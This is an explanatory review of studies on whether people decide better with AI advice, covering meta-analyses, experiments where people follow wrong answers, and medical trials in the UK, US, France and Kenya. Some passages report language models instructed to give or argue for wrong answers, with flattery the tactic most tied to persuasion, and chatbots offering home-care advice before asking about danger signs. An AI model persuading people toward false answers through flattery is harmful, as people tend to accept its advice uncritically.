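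Nearly 98% of the variation in the results reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular system. The experiments may also differ from everyday use. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People also seldom had a chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues recoded all 74 papers for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where the AI explained its answers and people got no such feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the average was +0.3, though the interval included zero. No experiment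 assigned feedback at random, so the papers that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Whether the pattern holds with newer models

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were classifiers and forecasting programs rather than generative models, and the search for studies ended seven months after ChatGPT appeared. The results already showed signs of change within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and her co-authors found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

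In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers describe a successor that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents carry out the meta-analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and regularly update it. By October 26, 2026, it included 420 papers and 1,955 effects, almost none of them from the earlier collection. The result looks much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20.

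The synergy figure comes from 171 effects in 54 experiments, far fewer than the headline number of papers suggests, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Those who did may have chosen tasks they expected it to do well. The collection includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were presumably out of date by October. The automation is a smaller worry, because when an agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage, it matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports the earlier explanation for creative work.

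A large experiment with recent models shows that a person with AI advice can fail to do better than either alone, even when there is plenty of room to improve. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a factual claim was correct or an AI agent's plan was dangerous. They chose sets of questions that models found difficult. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so anyone who could always tell which to believe would have scored 78%.

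When people saw Sonnet's three best answers with a short rationale for each, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their answers had become more like the model's, which made them less useful for correcting its mistakes. With a second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts, people scored 64.5%, about one point above Gemini alone. The researchers also tried computer rules that chose between the human and the AI answer according to how confident each was. Even the best rule scored an average of 0.3 points lower than always using the stronger of the two sources.

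Conversation may work better than a recommendation that the person can only accept or reject. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 39%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, which put them ahead of GPT-4o alone. Chatting with Llama raised it by 16 points, even though Llama alone did much worse than they did. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. In a conversation, a person can learn a method or a missing fact from a chatbot even when its answer is wrong. The two-option formula can't account for such gains because it assumes that every final answer comes from either the person or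 the AI.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to older data from 1,621 people who received an AI's recommendations and explanations but could not reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people without advice. The tasks were different, mostly judging the tone of reviews, so conversation may not explain the whole contrast. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and if a current model got nearly all of these questions right, a person could hardly improve on its answers.

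Synergy also appeared in a business task. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, starting from a standard ordering algorithm's recommendation. Those who also saw a language model's suggestion scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm, scored 0.484. The gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

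### Whether beating the AI is the right standard

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that synergy is the wrong goal, because it measures only relative accuracy, and only after the right answers are known. A person and an AI that both perform badly can achieve synergy by performing slightly less badly together. The measure also leaves out who is accountable, whether the errors fall on one group of people, and how much time the collaboration takes.

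The objection is strongest when the decision can't be left to the AI. If the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis, the realistic alternative to a doctor with AI is a doctor without it, so augmentation is the relevant measure. The same is true of most personal advice. The nurse will decide for herself whether to accept the clinic's offer, so she needs to know whether she will choose better with a chatbot than without one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a suitable measure where legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation.

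Even when a person must approve each decision, it's worth testing the AI alone to learn how much accuracy is lost to human control. If doctors with advice are right 86% of the time and the AI alone would be right 95% of the time, requiring a doctor's approval leads to nine more wrong diagnoses in every hundred. A hospital could reasonably accept those errors for the sake of accountability, but it needs to have tested the AI alone to make that decision sensibly.

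A second argument for keeping people involved is that they may prevent rare disasters. A referee of an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis wrote that people supervise algorithms because of errors in unusual cases, which average accuracy doesn't capture (the report is in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*). For example, suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, of which 49 cost £100 each and one costs £100,000. With a person in charge there are 143 errors, each costing £100, but the person always catches the disastrous one. The total cost falls from £104,900 to £14,300, although accuracy drops by about nine percentage points.

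This works only if people catch the disasters, and advice may make them worse at it. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people without assistance correctly judged 89.7% of one set of detailed but unsafe plans for AI agents. With the two kinds of assistance, people correctly judged 81.2% and 84.9%. The researchers did not design that comparison to establish cause, but it suggests that an assisted person may be a less reliable last line of defence than an unassisted one.

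The person may also have information that the AI lacks. In another experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 101 people estimated house prices with help from an AI that was given each house's address, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph, which the AI was not given. Alone, these participants were off by $200,510 on average, compared with $163,080 for the AI. With the AI's estimate, their average error was $148,009, significantly lower than the AI's alone. Participants who had no photograph did not detectably improve on the AI. So a person whose estimates are worse than the AI's can still improve on them by adding new information. This advantage may not last, since many current models could process the photograph too, and the nurse can tell her chatbot how much she likes her ward.

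People also have to realise which information is new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person who combines the evidence perfectly never does worse for seeing an informative AI recommendation. The paper also considers people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own judgement when both rest partly on the same facts. If the nurse and her chatbot have both relied on the same salary survey, and she takes their agreement as confirmation, she has counted the survey twice. In the model, this mistake can make advice from a weak AI worse than no advice. If the AI keeps improving while people go on double-counting, the AI alone eventually does better than the person with its advice, even when the person has information that the AI lacks.

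## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Advice makes people more accurate only if they gain more from the right answers they accept than they lose from the wrong ones. This takes skill in telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls "appropriate reliance." People can lack this skill whether they accept nearly all advice or hardly any.

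People can be quite bad at telling good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Participants could distinguish right from wrong advice somewhat, since they rejected roughly 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. But they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in only 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the advice.

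### The clues people use

If the nurse asks a chatbot how leaving the hospital would affect her pension, she probably doesn't know enough to check the answer. She has to judge it by clues such as how it's worded and whether it fits what she already thinks.

Fluency is some evidence that a human adviser knows a subject, because people who don't know it often hesitate or contradict themselves. It is much weaker evidence in a language model, which can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one. Fluency can still tempt people to trust a chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

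Explanations can mislead people in the same way. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues reported that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw contradictions in the explanation. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research showing that people ask for advice more often when the adviser seems confident.

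Agreement with one's own view is a better clue, but people misuse it. In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 63% of the time. Agreement is therefore a good reason to believe an answer, but a person who rejects the AI's answer because they disagree with it will be making a mistake more often than not.

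People often reject good advice, as the switching rates from Berger and colleagues show. The University of Milano-Bicocca press release describes the reasoning as something like "on average they know more than I do, but not in this particular case". In that study, people were furthest from making the best use of advice when the adviser was very good, and telling them how good they and the adviser were did not solve the problem. An experiment summarised in Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation* gave people extra data alongside an AI's prediction. They relied more on the AI when the data agreed with its prediction, and fell back on intuition when the two conflicted.

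The AI's wrong answers may also be hard to spot because they tend to come on questions that people also find hard. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which one person and the AI disagreed, then checked how a second person had answered without seeing the AI's advice. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong.

### When the advice is wrong on purpose

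*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how people react to deliberately bad advice. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers also counted blanks and random typing as declining.

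Some participants could also get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six correctly, but all of those tested failed the question about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded replies. In the repeat, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with access to it, the largest difference in the five experiments.

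The other three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
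| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, average accuracy in these three experiments fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the AI. Both figures are shares of all six questions, including those people declined to answer. Some people must have given up right answers, or stopped looking for them, because of the AI. If it had only led people to guess at questions they would otherwise have declined, the number of right answers would not have fallen.

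Many participants seem to have copied the AI's replies. Only two of the 18 recorded replies contained an answer that the researchers' marking scheme accepts (a green turtle and a white football shirt), so someone who copied every reply would have scored at most about 11%. Participants who had AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

Paying people for accuracy reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. People with AI became more accurate, and they consulted it less often when they had the choice, for example on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in the third experiment. They also declined slightly more often in the last two experiments. But they were still less accurate than people without AI and far less willing to decline. The researchers had predicted that money would make people without AI decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but they found no such weakening in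 any of the three experiments.

Under the payment rule, answering a question lost money on average unless the participant had at least an even chance of being right. In the last experiment, the average participant with AI stood to lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for those without it. These sums are tiny, and larger ones might have made people more careful. Participants also had little warning that the AI's advice was so poor, because nobody told them whether their answers were right.

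This design is good for studying how people react to error because following the advice nearly always led to a wrong answer, which makes any harm easy to see. When advice is usually right, it is hard to tell whether someone who follows it is being sensible or careless.

For the same reason, the design can't show whether access to a chatbot makes people more or less accurate overall. That depends on how often the chatbot is right and how people respond when it is. If it were right 95% of the time, people would do better to follow its advice than to answer "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a usually accurate AI. They also tested only one subject, films, where a mistake has few consequences.

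### Cognitive surrender

Another set of experiments varied whether the AI was right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

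In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the model consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They were right 71.0% of the time when the model was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people who worked alone.

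Participants who consulted the AI followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which people hand over part of a task, such as a sum, but keep thinking about the problem.

The 79.8% following rate makes the AI's influence look much larger than it was, because the AI's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. People working alone were wrong 54% of the time. Access to a wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the 53% of cases in which people consulted the AI, accuracy fell by about 27 points in those cases, which is still a large effect.

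"Surrender" is also an interpretation of people's answers, since the researchers did not observe their thinking. Someone who wrongly works out 10 cents and then gets the same answer from the chatbot has made a mistake without surrendering. Others may have tried to check the chatbot's rationale and failed. The experiments show that people often end up with the AI's wrong answer, but not how often they stopped thinking.

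Unlike the film experiments, these allow a rough estimate of the net effect. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, people's expected accuracy is

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*),

which exceeds the 45.8% they managed alone once *q* is above about 36%. An AI that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy to about 67%. This assumes that people would treat each right or wrong answer as they did in the experiment, and that the AI's errors were spread evenly over easy and hard puzzles. On those assumptions, people who are bad at spotting errors still benefit from a good adviser, although they do much worse than they would by always copying it.

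### Too much reliance or too little

People in these experiments followed most of the wrong advice they asked for, but in Berger and colleagues' data, people whose own answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. These results probably differ for several reasons.

People may reject wrong advice more readily when they already have an answer. In Berger's analysis, the advice contradicted a choice the person had already made, and people tend to defend their choices. Somebody who opens a chat window, or who has no idea what a cartoon turtle looked like, may have no choice to defend, so they can follow wrong advice without overruling their own judgement.

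Most of Berger's datasets used short recommendations, such as a diagnosis or a probability. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with a language model were more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer the model recommended.

But AI answers can also mislead people without a conversation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to each of 122 questions, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Seeing the answers made participants much more accurate on the questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong, where they adopted a wrong AI answer more than half the time.

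Whether people trust AI too much or too little therefore depends on the situation. A doctor who has made a diagnosis may dismiss a program's correct second opinion but accept a chatbot's advice about her boiler without question.

### What advice does to confidence

Wrong advice can make people both less accurate and more confident. In the one film experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with access to it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. People declined to answer less often in that experiment than in the others, possibly because being asked about their confidence encouraged them to guess.

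Shaw and Nave found a smaller rise in average confidence, from 65.3% to 77.0%, when people had access to the AI, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident. In a later experiment that asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. Still, their own odds of being right were 22% higher for each 10-point increase in confidence.

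A 440-person experiment suggests otherwise. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published it in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026, and Salvador (2026) describes it in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much the player had given them. Participants rated their confidence, saw an estimate they believed came from an AI, and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's own prediction.

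People became less confident in their predictions after receiving advice, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it. Advice can therefore influence people who appear to ignore it. Someone who keeps her prediction but feels less sure of it might bet less on it, or follow advice more readily the next time.

The results are compatible, because the experiments put people in different positions. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had committed to a prediction, and the advice always contradicted it. In the film and puzzle experiments, the advice could give people an answer when they had none or confirm what they already suspected, and either would naturally make them more confident. The researchers did not record people's first answers, so it is impossible to tell whom the AI contradicted and whom it reassured.

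The fall in confidence is also weaker evidence than the rise. Soleimanof and Neufeld did not include a group that received no advice, and some people may become less sure of a prediction just because they are asked about it twice. People also chose whether to reject the advice, so those who rejected it may already have differed from the rest. A fall in confidence isn't necessarily harmful, since it is reasonable to have some doubt about predictions of a stranger's generosity.

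People who know when they are likely to be wrong can use advice selectively, even if they cannot judge the advice itself. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Where the match was poor, confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice.

### Who follows wrong advice

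In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust in AI was the clearest predictor of how much people relied on it. People who trusted AI more consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and people who enjoy effortful thinking, were less affected by whether the AI was right. These are correlations, and Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have made people more inclined to say they trusted it. This may help explain why, in Musso and Kappes's study, people who trusted AI less were influenced just as much by its investment advice.

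In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The model was better at arguing for true answers than for false ones only when people had been very confident of their first answer. People may need some prior knowledge before they find a good argument more convincing than a bad one.

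Berger and colleagues sorted people in five datasets into three groups by how accurate they were without AI. All three groups gained from advice, and the groups that were more accurate alone were also more accurate with advice.

Time pressure made people less accurate without clearly making them worse at judging the AI. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle and counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Accuracy without AI fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, accuracy fell by about 8 or 9 points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Even under time pressure, those who received correct AI advice were far more accurate than people with neither AI nor time pressure. People who consulted the AI followed 72.3% of its wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without time pressure.

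Money and feedback together had a stronger effect. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice.

But pay and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. In the control group, accuracy was 42.4% without AI and 30.7% when the AI was wrong, a drop of about 12 points. With pay and feedback, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 45.5%, or about 19 points. People were trying harder and got more answers right without AI, so wrong advice could mislead them more often. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without AI.

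Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback helps people tell good advice from bad. Each participant discussed five difficult questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the model that always argued for the right answer persuaded them 67% of the time, and the model that always argued for a wrong one persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the first model persuaded them 38% of the time and the second 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

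People relied on the model heavily from the beginning and withdrew their trust only when they saw it make mistakes. Experience with a chatbot therefore teaches people to judge its advice only if they find out how the advice turned out. The nurse will soon learn whether a chatbot was right about tomorrow's trains, but she may have to wait until she retires to find out if its pension advice was correct.

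## Trials in medicine, business and forecasting

Doctors, shopkeepers and forecasters often find out eventually whether they were right, so their work is good for testing AI advice. An evaluator wants to know from each trial how well the AI and people each do alone, how well they do together, and where any gain was lost. Many trials leave out at least one of these.

When the AI scores higher than people working alone, trials can be compared by dividing people's improvement with the AI by the AI's lead over them. If people score 60% alone, the AI scores 80%, and people with the AI score 70%, the ratio is 10/20, or one half. A ratio of zero means that access to the AI made no difference, and a ratio above one means synergy, where people with the AI score higher than either does alone.

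### Members of the public with medical questions

In a trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, people who consulted language models did no better than a control group, although the models did better on their own. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical situations and said what condition might be responsible and what level of care it needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

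When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group on either measure.

Part of the loss occurred because users left out details. One participant, given a description of gallstones, told the chatbot about severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Even so, about two-thirds of conversations with GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition. Roughly half of the loss therefore happened before the model named a relevant condition, and half afterwards, when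 users failed to pick it out of the reply.

The participants were not ill themselves. Someone in real pain can say where it hurts when asked, but may be too unwell or frightened to read a long reply. The models were also from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases, each opening with a short, vague message from a patient. In July 2026, they gave the cases to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

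In one case, the patient wrote that they were throwing up and might have food poisoning. All three models replied with home care advice and warning signs, but none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medication. In later messages, the patient said they had diabetes, had skipped insulin and were breathing strangely. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill. Advice to sip water and eat toast is fine for food poisoning, but a patient might close the chat after reading it and go to bed.

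The researchers then added a system prompt telling the models to ask the most urgent questions first. First replies that gave home-care advice too early fell from nine to zero, but only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Without the prompt, the models did better when the danger was obvious. They responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions, and 8 of 9 times they corrected a patient who announced an unsafe plan. The test used four invented cases and ran each one once, so it shows that current models can still make this mistake, but not how often it harms patients.

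Missing details matter because much of a diagnosis comes from what the patient says. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases. How a patient describes the problem matters too. Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

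### Doctors working through written cases

Doctors know which facts matter, and a written case supplies most of them anyway. This removes much of the first kind of loss, but the second remains.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

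The researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 on its own, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used GPT-4 at most once before. Some of the gap could be because doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

The same group's second trial had better results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, such as how to follow up a lump in the lung that a scan had found by chance. Doctors scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The scores are low because points were available for every answer the experts thought reasonable, and no one gives all of them. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

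The type of question may explain why using GPT-4 raised these doctors' scores nearly to its own. A doctor who disagrees with a suggested diagnosis has to choose between it and their own, but a doctor planning treatment can add the AI's suggestions to their own list. The marking scheme also didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so part of the gain may come from writing more.

Both trials used a model from 2023, and later trials have mostly found clearer gains in diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 with a system prompt designed for collaborative diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% and 82% in the two collaborative workflows, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

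*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of GPT-5 with 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists. The doctors could name up to three possible diagnoses for each difficult case. Their answers included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

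Nearly all of the loss in that trial came from doctors relying too little on GPT-5's advice. Doctors corrected their first answer in only 85 of the 178 cases where it was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

The trial also shows why a control group matters. Before they saw any suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the control group, perhaps because they put less effort into an answer they knew they could change. Comparing their accuracy before and after the suggestions would have shown a gain of 32 percentage points, but the difference between the groups was 20.

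Doctors were less resistant to wrong advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw the answers of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. CORA's own accuracy on these questions was 87.5%, as inferred from the published counts.

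The doctors also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they thought no source supported CORA, but only 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases) if they thought one did. Citations helped the doctors recognise good advice but also made some bad advice look good. The numbers are small, though, and doctors already inclined to believe an answer may be more likely to think its sources support it.

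The scores below measure different things, so only the last column allows even a rough comparison between trials.

| Trial | AI used | AI alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | Share of the AI's lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 92% | 74% | 76% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 43.7% | 35.7% | 43.0% | 91% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Custom GPT-4 | 90% | 75% | 82% and 85% | 47% and 67% |
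| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 77.1% | 37.2% | 57.5% | 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA, using Llama 4 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 82.6% | 71% |

In every row, doctors scored higher with the AI than without it, though the gain in the first row could be due to chance. None of the groups beat the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, augmentation without synergy, in their meta-analysis.

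People who know less may gain more from AI advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of those without one were. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues with doctors in a lower-middle-income country, who first took a course on using AI. They scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. The course may have helped them use the model, but since everyone with the AI also took the course, the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

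### How far ahead the AI can be

The AI's lead over doctors can now be much larger than in most of these trials. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests are worth their cost. Both the system and the human physicians started with incomplete cases and had to ask questions and order tests, as they would with a real patient.

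Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the hard set contained 304 cases and that physicians without references got only 22% of them right. The same article cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas in a hospital, specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard.

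The 83% is MAI-DxO's accuracy on its own, not the accuracy of physicians who use its advice. If its advice closed half the gap between physicians and the system on the hard cases, as GPT-5's did for the kidney specialists, physicians would be right about 60% of the time, up from 36%. That would be a large improvement, but they would still miss many diagnoses that the system had found. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also didn't show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

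### Real patients in Kenya

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can ignore its advice.

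*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers and compared 39,849 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

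Those error rates are very high, partly because the reviewers counted omissions such as a missing follow-up plan. The reviewers agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. They saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could have made the care look better than it was.

At first, officers largely ignored the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower among officers who had it, a difference that could easily be chance. The software generated alerts for the comparison group without displaying them, so the researchers could compare how often visits in each group ended with a serious concern unresolved. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups did. Penda then appointed enthusiastic officers to coach their colleagues and told each officer how they ranked at resolving red alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved concern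 fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of nearly the same tool almost immediately afterwards, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main measure was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officer did not.

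After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The adjusted result is still compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

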